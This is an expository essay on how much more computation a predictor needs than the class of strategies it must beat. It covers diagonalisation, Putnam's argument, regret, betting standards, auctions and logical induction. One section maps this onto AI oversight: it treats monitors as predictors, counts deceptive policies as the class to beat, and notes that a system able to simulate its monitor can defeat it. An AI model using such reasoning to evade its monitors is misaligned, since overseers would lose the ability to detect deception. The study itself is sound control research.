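# How much more a predictor must compute than the strategies it has to beat

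## What does it mean to outperform a whole class of strategies?

Sequence prediction is the task of guessing the next item in a series from the items before it, such as the next day's weather, the next letter of a text, or the next bit in a string of zeros and ones. Computer scientists study both how good a method's guesses are and how much computation it uses. Both matter when a single predictor has to do at least as well as every strategy in some large collection, such as every program that runs within a given time limit. Such a predictor generally has to compute more than any one of the strategies it must match. How much more depends on what "at least as well" means, and researchers have used at least four definitions. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to have one AI system watch another for deception, though most of the theory was developed for much simpler objects.

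### Predictors, strategies and time limits

In the simplest setting, a sequence of zeros and ones is revealed one bit at a time, and the predictor guesses each bit from all the bits before it. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, defines a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of bits and always returns a single bit. Other authors let the predictor output a probability instead, such as 70% that the next bit is a 1.

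A strategy class is the set of programs that the predictor has to match or beat, and almost any set can serve as one. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies agents that choose between options rather than guess bits, and its examples of a class include all computable strategies, all three-layer neural networks and all computer programs of eight megabytes. More commonly, the class is defined by a time limit and contains every program that takes at most t(n) steps on the n-th bit. If t(n) is 10n, a program in the class may spend ten steps on the first bit and 10,000 on the thousandth.

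Authors differ a little in how they count steps. For a program that writes out a sequence, Legg counts all the steps before the n-th symbol appears, including those spent on earlier symbols. By that count, a program that is allowed 10n steps for the n-th bit, and uses them all on every bit, would have taken about five million steps by the thousandth bit.

Most programs in a class like this are useless as strategies, but that hardly helps the predictor. It has to compete with whichever program suits the sequence, without knowing in advance which one that is.

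### Counting steps and gates

The running time of a program is the number of elementary steps it takes, written as a function of the size n of its input. O-notation describes how fast that number grows, ignoring constant factors and slower-growing terms. A program that takes 3n² + 20n steps runs in O(n²) time because the squared term dominates for large n. At n = 1,000, it accounts for 3,000,000 of the 3,020,000 steps. Formally, f(n) is O(g(n)) if there is a constant c such that f(n) is at most c·g(n) for all large n. Since c can be any constant, the class of O(n²) programs includes one that takes n² steps and another that takes 5,000n². The class therefore limits how fast the number of steps can grow, but not how many steps a program can take at any given n.

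Growth like n, n² or n³ is polynomial, and growth like 2ⁿ is exponential. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is a number with 31 digits. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares the difference to that between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting up to it. Theorists generally call a program efficient if its running time is at most polynomial. This convention is attractive partly because a polynomial-time program that calls a polynomial-time subroutine still runs in polynomial time overall. Aaronson grants that a program taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be far faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, and that some growth rates fall between polynomial and exponential.

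The convention of counting any polynomial running time as efficient also obscures differences in how much computation prediction takes. If the strategies in a class take n² steps and the predictor takes n³, both count as efficient, but at n = 1,000 the predictor takes a thousand times as many steps. Some results about predictors therefore need a finer scale than "polynomial or not".

Other results count gates instead of steps. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of input bits, and its size is the number of gates. Checking whether two bits differ takes four gates in the obvious design: an OR, an AND, a NOT and a final AND. A program that runs for t steps on inputs of one length converts into a circuit with not much more than t gates. A family of small circuits may not convert back into a fast program, because it can use a different circuit for each input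 length, with useful facts built in that no fast program could compute. Claiming that a small circuit exists is therefore weaker than presenting a fast program, and the claim can be true even if nobody knows how to find the circuit.

### Four standards for beating a class

Under the simplest standard, the predictor must learn every sequence that the class can generate. Here each member of the class is a program that writes out an endless sequence, and the predictor sees only the output of one of them. Legg counts a predictor as able to learn a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct. That point may come very late, and there may be no way to tell that it has passed.

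A single known member is easy to predict. The predictor counts the bits so far, runs the member's program until it outputs one more, and reports that bit. Prediction is difficult when the predictor doesn't know which member is generating the bits. Even a complicated generator can be easy to predict. For example, it takes a long program to generate a thousand patternless bits followed by endless zeros, but a predictor that always answers 0 makes no mistakes after the first thousand bits.

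Legg's definition demands nothing on data from outside the class, which is where most real data comes from. The second standard, low regret, covers that case. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces it with a guessing game. In each round an adversary picks a number yₜ between 0 and 1, the player guesses xₜ, and the player pays the squared difference. After T rounds,

Regret = Σ(xₜ − yₜ)² − minₓ Σ(x − yₜ)²

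The first sum is the player's total loss. The second is the total loss of the best single guess x, chosen in hindsight and repeated in every round. More generally, regret is a predictor's total loss minus the total loss of the best member of the class. The class now supplies predictions to compare against, and the data can come from anywhere, even from an adversary who sees each guess before choosing the number. The predictor succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In Orabona's game, guessing the average of all past numbers is enough. This keeps the regret at or below 4 + 4 ln T, which is about 60 after a million rounds.

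Regret measures performance only relative to a class of strategies, so low regret against a weak class means little. If the numbers run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the best constant guess is one half, which loses a quarter per round, and the running average does about as badly, even though the pattern is easy to predict. *Prediction strategies without loss* (2010) considers a much richer class, all programs that predict within a time bound. It gives an algorithm whose score falls short of any such program's by an amount that grows with the square root of the program's size times the number of rounds. For a program of size 100 and a million rounds, that comes to 10,000 points, up to a constant factor, or about one point per hundred rounds. The algorithm runs in exponential time.

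A third standard uses betting, with the predictor's probabilities as prices. If the predictor puts 70% on the next bit being a 1, anyone may pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a 1 comes up. Now suppose every tenth bit is a 1. A program that buys one ticket before each of those bits makes 30 cents each time, without end, and the predictor can stop this only by raising its price at those positions, which amounts to learning the pattern. The predictor meets the standard if no member of the class can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited loss. The members of the class place the bets, and they need not predict most of the bits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to mathematical statements, with shares that pay a dollar if the statement is true.

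Oesterheld and colleagues use a standard related to the betting standard, in which each strategy recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent may keep ignoring a strategy's promises that exceed its own estimate only if its tests of that strategy keep showing that they are too high. An agent can meet this standard and still have high regret. Suppose it chooses between a safe option that gives a reward of one half and a second option that gives 1 if the agent's own program picks the safe one, and 0 otherwise. If the agent always takes the safe option, its regret is calculated as half a point per round, because the second option is counted as giving 1, but it would get nothing if it switched. No deterministic agent can keep its regret low in this game, though one can meet the promise standard by always taking the safe option. Low regret becomes possible if the agent can randomise independently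 of the problem.

The fourth standard is that the predictor should pass every test in the class. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a medical board that audits a program for estimating patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives patient files, each with an outcome attached. Either all the outcomes are real or all were drawn at random using the program's probabilities. The program passes if no test in the class gives a positive verdict noticeably more often in one case than in the other. The members of this class only test forecasts and make none of their own. Theorists call such a test a distinguisher and a model that passes them all a simulator. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) and its successor, *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), study how large a simulator must be.

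Passing every test can be far easier than predicting correctly. Dwork and colleagues imagine that every outcome is fixed in advance, half of them one way and half the other, but no efficient observer can tell which individuals will have which outcome. A predictor that answers 50% for everybody passes. By Legg's standard, which counts correct guesses, the same predictor has learned nothing. Such cases are probably common among programs that need little computation. Aaronson describes pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from random bits. He notes that modern cryptography rests on the belief that some known candidates work, though nobody had proved it. If a class contains these generators, the choice of standard can determine whether the predictor's task is trivial or nearly hopeless.

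### Three costs and one ratio

Three amounts of computation are easy to confuse here. The first is what a single member of the class uses, which for a time-limited class is at most the limit. The second is what it takes to run all the members side by side. The third is the least that any predictor needs to meet the chosen standard, whatever method it uses.

Legg builds a predictor in the obvious way, by running every program up to a given length. The ones it has to match are programs that, once n is large, reach the n-th symbol of their sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n bits, Legg's predictor runs every program of length n or less for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, discards those whose output disagrees with the bits so far, and copies the next bit from the first remaining program in a fixed ordering. As n grows, the search eventually finds the true generator, or another program that writes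 the same sequence, and from then on the predictor is always right. At n = 20, it runs about 2.1 million programs for about 2.1 million steps each, or about 4.4 trillion steps to predict one bit. A single program that meets the time limit reaches the same bit in at most 2.1 million steps.

A predictor can match its rivals without running them. Orabona's class of constant guesses is infinite, so nobody could run all its members, but the running average competes with all of them by storing only a sum and a count. The computation needed to run a class is therefore a poor guide to the computation needed to beat it. However, when a class contains every strategy below a time limit, the predictor must compute more than the strategies do. Otherwise, by diagonalisation, a strategy in the class could run the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts.

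The overhead factor is the least computation a predictor needs to meet the standard, divided by the computation limit for one strategy. If each strategy may use a million steps per bit and the predictor needs at least five million, the overhead factor is 5. It may be constant, or it may grow with n, slowly or very fast. Oesterheld and colleagues state their results in this form, comparing the agent's running time with the time limit for a single strategy. This ratio is the right one to study because whoever picks a strategy has to run only that one, while the predictor has to be ready for every strategy in the class.

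### The same terms in AI oversight

In AI oversight, the predictor is a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes one kind, an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers) and flags whatever looks suspicious or harmful. A monitor is quite literally a predictor under the definition in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will do harm. The strategy class is the set of deceptive policies that the watched system has enough compute to run. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) sets a formal precedent for treating hidden misbehaviour as a class.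 In it, an attacker alters a function from a known class so that it behaves differently on a secret trigger input, and a defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. For oversight, the comparison is between the compute the system can use on a single deception and the compute its overseer needs for the best predictor. The mapping is imperfect in at least one way, because a monitor has to predict only one property of the system's behaviour, often just whether it is harmful, and that can be much easier than predicting every bit of the output.

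## Why can no predictor be as cheap as the class it beats?

A predictor might guess whichever bit has come up more often so far, and guess 0 when the two are tied. Anyone who knows this rule can write a sequence that it always gets wrong, by working out each guess in advance and writing the other bit.

| Bits so far | Majority rule's guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
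| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence starts 1010 and alternates forever, and the majority rule gets every bit wrong. A predictor that starts with 0 and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit makes only one mistake on this sequence. But that predictor also gets every bit wrong on a sequence built by choosing the opposite of each of its guesses. It guesses 0, so the first bit is 1. It guesses 0 again, so the second bit is 1, and the sequence continues as all 1s. The majority rule makes only one mistake on that sequence.

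The argument is diagonalisation, and it works on every predictor p that always returns an answer. Let q be the program that repeatedly runs p on the bits so far and writes down the opposite of p's guess. Writing q doesn't require knowing how p works.

To produce each bit, q runs p once and flips the result. If p takes 10n steps on the n-th bit, q produces the first four bits in 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100 steps, plus four flips and a little bookkeeping. At the thousandth bit, p takes 10,000 steps and q perhaps 10,005. In a circuit, the flip is a single NOT gate. In a neural network that guesses 1 when its output is positive, reversing the signs in the last layer flips the guess without adding any computation.

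If p runs in O(n) time per bit, so does q, and p gets every bit of q's sequence wrong. A predictor that learns every sequence an O(n) program can write therefore can't run in O(n) time per bit itself. The conclusion is slightly looser with an exact limit in place of O-notation. If the limit at the thousandth bit is 10,000 steps, the argument rules out predictors that take up to about 9,995. It doesn't show how far above the limit a successful predictor has to go.

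The other standards for beating a class fail in the same way. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the version for predictors that output probabilities, in which the program writes, at each step, a bit that p gave a probability of at most one half. Under logarithmic loss, a common penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true bit, p loses at least one bit per round. A strategy that gives every true bit a probability of one loses nothing, so after a million rounds p's regret is at least a million. Under the betting standard, a ticket on the right bit never costs more than 50 cents, so a trader who can run p makes at least 50 cents every round. A test for whether the less likely bit came up is positive every time on the real sequence, but at most about half the time on bits drawn from p's probabilities.

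### Putnam's learning machine

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963 as an attack on Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed at a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. Sterkenburg reconstructs it in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018). Putnam treated such a formula as the design for a machine that learns from data, and he placed two conditions on it. If the observations follow a pattern that some program can compute, the formula must, from some point on, give each next observation a probability above one half. The formula must also be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. The flipped sequence shows that no formula meets both conditions. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Oakes reached a similar result in statistics in 1985, and Dawid connected it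 to Putnam's the same year.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) quotes a second observation by Putnam, that for every learning machine T there is another, T′, that learns everything T can learn and more. T′ can guess the opposite of T for as long as T has been wrong on every bit, and copy T after T's first correct guess. On the sequence that makes T wrong on every bit, T′ is always right. On any other sequence, T eventually gets a bit right, and from then on T′ makes the same guesses as T and learns whatever T learns. T′ takes only a few more steps than T, so any class defined by O-notation that contains T also contains T′. The same construction then improves on T′, so the class has no best member.

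One of Putnam's examples was the law that every prime-numbered position in a series is red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and he wanted to consider only laws on which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law, so any formula faithful to those methods should be able to establish it too. Under Carnap's restriction, one computable predictor can learn every sequence that follows such a short-range law without exceptions, but it isn't guaranteed to learn any other sequence, however simple. The dispute was about which patterns belong in the class, and diagonalisation can't settle that.

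Putnam believed that his argument does not apply to ordinary science. Scientists propose hypotheses over time and use the first one that fits all the data so far, and this method finds any computable pattern that somebody eventually proposes. Sterkenburg objects that this compares a general scheme with a specific formula. Once the procedure for proposing hypotheses is a definite program, the method is just another computable predictor, and someone can flip its guesses just as with any other.

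The flipped sequence is one of many on which p fails. If p learns a sequence and makes its last mistake at bit m, the first m bits determine all the rest, because from there on the sequence follows p's guesses. So p can learn no more sequences than there are finite strings, and Belot points out that this leaves uncountably many on which it fails. Most of those are sequences that no program could write, so they belong to no strategy class. Among computable sequences, p's successes and failures are both countably infinite, though Belot shows that the successes are still rare in a topological sense. Rarity in this sense doesn't imply low probability, so real data might still come mostly from sequences that p learns.

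A weighted average of all computable predictors, with more weight on those that have predicted well so far, does match the whole class. For logarithmic loss, Sterkenburg proves that its regret against any one of them is at most minus the logarithm of that predictor's starting weight. Against a predictor with a starting weight of 1/1,024, that is at most ten bits of extra loss over an endless sequence. But no program can compute this average, so it is the extreme case of overhead, requiring more than any finite amount of computation. A computable approximation doesn't solve the problem, because Putnam's argument applies to it too.

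### Longer programs and slower programs

Putnam's argument separates what programs can compute from what they can't, but a limit on resources requires a finer distinction, which Legg supplied for program length. Here, the complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. Since q is p plus a short wrapper, the flipped sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than p. Legg concludes that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have complexity of at least about n.

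Suppose the wrapper adds 50 bits, and a 900-bit predictor is meant to learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,000. The sequence that flips each of its predictions has a complexity of at most 950, so the predictor should learn it, but it gets every bit wrong.

Legg also shows that this bound is nearly the best possible, since a predictor of length n + O(log n) is enough. Like Legg's time-limited predictor, it copies a program that fits the data, but it runs all programs of up to n bits with no time limit. Some programs write a few bits and then run forever without writing more, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. The predictor therefore has a built-in number h, the count of programs of up to n bits that never stop writing. It waits until h programs have written enough bits and ignores the others. From some point on, those h programs are exactly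 the ones that write endless sequences. For n = 1,000, storing h takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the code has a fixed length.

This predictor is short but can be extremely slow, because nothing limits how long it waits. Legg remarks that the results extend to time and memory, but only the lower bound does, since its proof requires only that flipping one bit take little time and memory. Legg's upper bound of n + O(log n) is therefore not a bound on how much extra time a predictor needs.

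*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) gives an example for running time. A speed prior assigns higher probability to strings that short, fast programs can write. In the paper's version, each program that writes a string contributes 2 to the power of minus its length, divided by its running time, so a 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps contributes roughly one millionth. Predictions based on this prior make only O(log n) mistakes in the first n bits of any sequence that a polynomial-time program can write. For a million bits, that is a modest multiple of 20. If a program could compute the prior in polynomial time, even approximately, then another polynomial-time program could write the sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one predicted. The predictor would make n mistakes in the first n bits of that sequence, which contradicts the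 O(log n) bound, so no polynomial-time program can compute the prior.

The upper bounds are far above the lower bound. Filan and colleagues' algorithm for this prior takes doubly exponential time, and their algorithm for an older speed prior due to Schmidhuber takes exponential time. They also show that Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time to compute along any sequence that a polynomial-time program writes. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the polynomial depends on the sequence, and no single polynomial covers them all. For the case where one polynomial limit is fixed in advance, they cite a 1989 result by Vovk that gives a polynomial-time predictor for a broad family of simple distributions, though sequences that need a higher limit can still defeat it.

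### When the data are indifferent

The argument so far relies on a sequence that contradicts one particular predictor, and natural data may not behave like that. But under an assumption like those used in cryptography, a time-limited class can lack a best member even when the data don't depend on any predictor.

One predictor dominates another if its chance of getting the first n bits all correct is never smaller than the other's by more than a constant factor. The theorem is that a machine running in O(f(n)) time can't, in general, dominate every machine that runs in O(f(n)) time. For the proof, let f(n) = 2ⁿ and let g(n) be the number of times 2 divides n, so g(12) = 2. Suppose the n-th bit from a pseudorandom source takes 2ⁿ·g(n) steps to compute, and any predictor that uses fewer steps can do no better than guess that bit.

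A predictor that takes 3·2ⁿ steps can compute the bits at positions where g(n) is at most 3, and has to guess the others. A rival that takes 4·2ⁿ steps can also compute the bits where g(n) is exactly 4, at positions 16, 48, 80 and every 32nd position after that. Each of these positions doubles the rival's chance of a perfect record relative to the predictor's. By bit 320 there have been ten such positions, so the rival's chance is 1,024 times the predictor's. The ratio keeps growing, so no constant bounds it. Yet both machines run in O(2ⁿ) time, and a third that takes 5·2ⁿ steps outperforms the rival in the same way.

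This assumption is stronger than the usual one in cryptography, that no polynomial-time shortcut exists, because it rules out even shortcuts that save a constant factor. The example also relies on O-notation allowing any constant. If every machine must stay within 4·2ⁿ steps, the one that uses all of them does as well on this source as any other. The theorem still shows that the absence of a best member needn't come from malice or self-reference.

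Oesterheld and colleagues prove a different kind of lower bound. Under their promise standard, an agent needs failed tests to justify rejecting a strategy's high promises, and testing a strategy means taking the option it recommends. If the class contains every strategy computable in O(g(t)) time, where t is the round number, then no agent computable in O(g(t)) time meets the standard. The theorem assumes that infinitely often the agent has at least two options and expects less than the maximum reward of 1.

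To prove this, suppose an agent can choose a reward of 0.6 or 0.1, takes the 0.6 and expects to get it. Consider a strategy that runs the agent, recommends whichever option the agent won't take, and promises a reward of 1. That promise always exceeds the agent's own estimate. But the agent never takes the recommended option, so it never tests the strategy and rejects it forever without evidence. The strategy needs barely more computation than the agent, so it belongs to the class the agent has to beat.

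The proof works even if the strategy's advice is bad. In the example the advice is terrible, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring it. The bound comes from requiring an agent to test every large promise, so anyone who thinks some promises should be ignored without testing will find it less troubling than Putnam's result. The bound is almost exact for the standard itself, because an auction among strategies, described by the same authors, meets that standard with very little extra time.

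### Whoever can run the other wins

All the flipping arguments need an opponent with enough computation to run the predictor. The philosopher Michael Scriven had argued that human choices are unpredictable in principle, since a person who wants to avoid prediction could duplicate the predictor's calculation and then do something else. In the 1960s, David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that he tacitly assumes both sides can finish their calculations. Each side has to work through the other's calculation, so there may be no amounts of computation that would let both finish.

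Suppose the predictor reaches its answer in 900,000 steps and the avoider has a million. The avoider can run the predictor's calculation itself and then do the opposite. The predictor can't fix this by foreseeing the trick and reversing its guess, because the avoider duplicates the calculation through to the final prediction, including any reversal. If the predictor can instead use several million steps while the avoider still has one million, the avoider has to act before it can find out the prediction. The predictor can then simulate the avoider and predict its choice correctly.

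Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there is some avoider it can't predict, but they deny that this implies there is an avoider that no predictor can predict. The two claims are easy to confuse in ordinary language, but only the first follows from the flip.

Legg constructs a single sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. A combined predictor runs all the shorter ones and copies whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of the combined predictor's guess, so the short predictor it copied is wrong too. Since there are only finitely many short predictors, all of them keep making mistakes forever. The program that generates this sequence has to run every one of them. Legg proves that any sequence they all fail to learn is slow to compute: when n is large, no program can keep producing the k-th bit in fewer than 2ᵏ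 steps as k grows. The side that must prepare for everything the other might do therefore needs more computation.

An opponent without the predictor's code can still make it wrong on 90% of the bits by flipping the guesses of a copy that agrees with it on 90% of them. Even if no opponent can build a rough copy, the flipping strategy may still exist in the class, and its existence would refute a guarantee covering every member. For AI monitors, whether a real opponent could find that strategy is often the more pressing question.

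### Private coins

A predictor can also hide its next guess from an opponent that knows its code by tossing coins the opponent can't see. If it guesses every bit by a fair toss, it will be right about half the time whatever the opponent does. Over 1,000 bits it will make about 500 mistakes, whereas the opponent could make a deterministic predictor get all 1,000 wrong.

An opponent that can run the predictor can keep the predictor from being right more than half the time. Legg describes an opponent that runs the predictor many times to estimate its probabilities and then writes the less likely bit. If the opponent can toss its own coins, it needs only one run. Suppose the predictor guesses 1 with probability r. The opponent runs it with fresh coin tosses and writes the opposite of the result. The predictor is then right with probability 2r(1 − r), which is never more than one half and is 42%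 at r = 0.7.

Legg therefore leaves randomness out of the main analysis because it "complicates things without avoiding this fundamental problem". That seems right for learning a sequence. When the opponent estimates the probabilities accurately enough to settle on a definite bit each time, a program can generate the resulting sequence, yet the randomised predictor still does no better on it than random guessing, so it hasn't learned the sequence.

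A predictor with more computing power than the class needs randomness to turn that advantage into low regret. Suppose the class has two members, "always 0" and "always 1". An opponent that can run a deterministic predictor can make it wrong in all of 1,000 rounds, while one of the two constant strategies is right at least 500 times. The regret is therefore at least 500, however the predictor is designed. With coin tosses hidden from the opponent, some algorithms have average regret per round that shrinks towards zero, both against this class and against much larger ones that they have enough computing power to run.

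Randomising its guesses doesn't remove a predictor's need to compute more than the class. If some member of the class can work out the predictor's probabilities and write the less likely bit each time, that member predicts its own sequence perfectly. The predictor is wrong at least half the time on average, so its expected regret grows by at least half a point per round. Randomising does give some protection if working out the predictor's probabilities takes much more computation than making a single guess, but whether it does depends on the predictor.

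Oesterheld and colleagues grant that artificial agents can nearly always randomise independently in practice, since an adversary could predict an agent's random numbers only by knowing the machine's exact state and any video streams or hardware noise that feed into them. But they don't think rationality should require low regret, and with it randomisation. They argue that a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent faces, and that it would be odd for the theory to depend on unpredictable coins happening to be easy to get.

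Their more concrete complaint is that low regret can mean low reward. In their example, an agent picks option A with probability p, and the rewards depend on p. Option A gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and option B always gives p/4 more. An agent that always picks A gets 0.75, but its regret is 0.25 because B would have given 1. An agent that always picks B gets only 0.25 but has no regret, because the two options give the same reward when p is zero. An agent that tosses a fair coin has an expected reward of about 0.56 and a regret of about 0.06. Minimising regret here therefore means choosing the policy with the lowest reward. This conflict arises because the rewards depend on the agent's own probabilities. When the data don't depend on the predictor, the conflict disappears and low regret is again a reasonable goal.

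## How small can the surcharge be?

Diagonalisation proves that there is a surcharge, also called the overhead factor, but doesn't show how large it is. Researchers bound it from above by building predictors that beat an infinite class and counting the steps they take. In the most efficient known construction, the surcharge must grow forever but can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The slowest known construction takes doubly exponential time.

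These constructions need different amounts of computation partly because they meet different standards. Much of the remaining difference comes from how quickly they work through the strategies. No predictor can run infinitely many strategies at once, so each construction lists them and works down the list gradually. A predictor that works down the list slowly needs little computation, but it may take an extremely long time to reach the strategy that matters.

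### An auction among strategies

The construction that needs the least extra computation is the auction that Oesterheld and colleagues designed for their promise standard. To meet this standard, an agent must test the high promises it rejects and must not overestimate its own rewards on average.

In every round, each strategy bids the reward it promises, which lies between 0 and 1, up to the amount it owns. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner then pays its bid and keeps whatever reward the option brings. A strategy that keeps its promises breaks even, while one that exaggerates loses money until it can't outbid the others.

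All strategies start with nothing, so the auction also gives them small allowances. Each strategy's total allowance must grow without limit, so that a strategy that has lost everything can always be tested again. But the average amount given out per round must shrink towards zero, because allowances let strategies bid more than they earn. One scheme that works gives the i-th strategy 1/(n·i²) in round n if i is less than n, and nothing otherwise. Over a million rounds, this comes to less than 24 points for all the strategies together. Since no strategy that has bid can end up in debt, the agent's estimates can exceed its actual rewards by at most that total, or about 0.00002 per round.

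Suppose the agent always chooses between a reward of 0.6 and a reward of 0.1. The first strategy on the list recommends the better option and promises 0.6. The second recommends the worse option and promises 1. Within a few rounds the first strategy can afford its bid, and from then on it nearly always wins, paying 0.6 and getting 0.6 back. The second must save more than 0.6 before it can win. It first wins around round 29, when it pays everything it has and gets 0.1 back. Its next win comes around round 210, and each later wait is about seven times as long as the one before. In a million rounds it wins six times, and the agent loses about three points of reward as a result. It never stops winning, and the standard requires this because the option it recommends might someday start to yield a high reward.

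To choose a winner, the auction has to run every strategy that might bid, but it can ignore a strategy until its first allowance because the strategy has no money before then. If four strategies have started by round t and the slowest takes 50·g(t) steps, running them all takes at most 200·g(t) steps. For a class containing every strategy computable in O(g(t)) time, both the number of started strategies and the largest constant in front of g(t) have to grow, because the class is infinite and its constants can be arbitrarily large. But a designer can make both grow slowly by delaying when new strategies, especially slow ones, receive their first allowance. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the auction can run in O(g(t)·q(t)) time, barely above the lower bound for this standard, where q(t) is any function that grows without limit and can itself be computed quickly.

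The allowance scheme in the example requires much more computation than that. It starts a new strategy every round, so by round 1,000 the auction is running 999 of them. A small surcharge requires a scheme that starts strategies much less often.

The benefit of this extra computation is clearest in a problem the agent can't solve by calculation. Suppose that in round t it chooses between a sure reward, which varies from round to round, and a bet that pays 1 if the binary digit of π at position 2ᵗ is a 1. By round 100, the position number has 31 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find the digit. If such digits look random to any fast computation, the agent learns to value the bet at one half, so it takes the bet when the sure reward is lower than that and refuses it when the sure reward is higher. It learns this because the class contains a strategy that promises exactly the sure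 reward, and others that recommend the bet and promise slightly less than one half. The agent may still choose badly for a long time before it learns this.

The standard also leaves much of the agent's behaviour open. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Two agents that meet the standard can learn either to cooperate or to betray each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents can come arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. The auction adds little computation, but it guarantees only a minimum level of reward for the agent, which is less than a prediction standard usually demands.

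### A universal betting strategy

A predictor of bits can match every bettor that runs within a time limit by using somewhat more computation. Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues (2024) built such a predictor in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* to prove a theorem that links betting to cryptography. In their basic game, a bettor starts with one dollar and divides its capital between 0 and 1 before each bit. The stake on the correct bit doubles and the other stake is lost, so a bettor that always splits its capital evenly stays at one dollar.

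The construction also works in harsher games, in which the winning stake grows by a factor of less than two. Suppose the factor is 1.5, and the sequence has a 0 at every second position and random bits elsewhere. A bettor can put everything on 0 at the predictable positions and split its capital evenly between 0 and 1 at the others. Its capital then grows without limit, by a factor of 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 every two bits. If winning stakes grew by a factor of less than about 1.41, this bettor would lose capital instead. The harshest game that some efficient bettor can still win is a measure of how predictable the sequence is.

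The universal strategy is a pool of bettors. It lists all programs and gives program k the fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the starting dollar. Program k starts betting when the sequence is 2ᵏ bits long. Until then, the pool splits that program's share evenly between 0 and 1. Program 10 starts at bit 1,024, and by the millionth bit the pool is running 19 programs.

Many programs on the list aren't valid betting strategies, and no general method can determine in advance which ones will always stay within the time limit t(n), so the pool checks them as it runs. If a program takes too long on some stretch of the sequence or places bets that break the rules, the pool freezes that program's share and splits it evenly from then on.

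To work out its capital after n bits, the pool checks about log n programs on each of the n initial stretches of the sequence, and each check can take t(n) steps, for a total of t(n)·n·log n. With a limit of n² steps and a sequence of 1,000 bits, a single bettor takes at most a million steps and the pool takes about ten billion. Much of that work repeats earlier checks. A pool that stored its results would only have to run each program on the newest bit, and its surcharge would probably be close to log n. Nandakumar and colleagues didn't need the faster version, because t(n)·n·log n is polynomial whenever t(n) is.

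In return, the pool's capital never falls below some constant fraction of the capital of any bettor that runs within t(n) steps. This holds on every sequence and after every bit, so if a bettor's capital grows without limit, the pool's does too. But the fraction can be tiny. Suppose program 10 predicts every bit correctly. After 1,024 bits it would have 2¹⁰²⁴ dollars betting alone, while the pool has only just started to follow it and may have gained nothing. After ten more bits, program 10's share of the pool has grown from 1/1,024 of a dollar to one dollar. From then on, the pool stays behind by a factor of up to 2¹⁰³⁴.

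This is less absurd when stated as regret. A bettor that puts three quarters of its capital on a 1 in effect predicts a 1 with 75% probability, so any bettor in the fair game is also a predictor. Under logarithmic loss, the pool loses at most 1,034 bits more than program 10 over an endless sequence. Ten of these bits come from program 10's starting weight, as they would in the uncomputable average of all predictors. The other 1,024 come from waiting. For program 20, waiting adds over a million bits.

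### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

The rival strategies in this pool receive only the bits as input. A trader that also receives the predictor's prices, without having to compute them, is harder to guard against. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that withstands such traders, but it takes far more computation to run.

The algorithm applies the betting standard to mathematical statements and sets new prices for them each day, while a slow background process proves theorems one by one. A trader's strategy for the day is a rule that determines how much it buys or sells at any given prices. The class contains every trader whose rules a program can write in polynomial time, for any polynomial.

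A subroutine called TradingFirm combines all these traders into one. It lists them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit, and trader k joins on day k. Nobody knows in advance how much a trader must risk before its strategy pays off, so the firm runs one copy of each trader with a budget of one dollar, another with two dollars, and so on. It scales down any trade that could lose more than the copy's budget. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so trader 3 with a five-dollar budget has weight 1/256. With these weights, the copies together can't lose more than two dollars. If any one copy's winnings grow without limit, the firm's do too.

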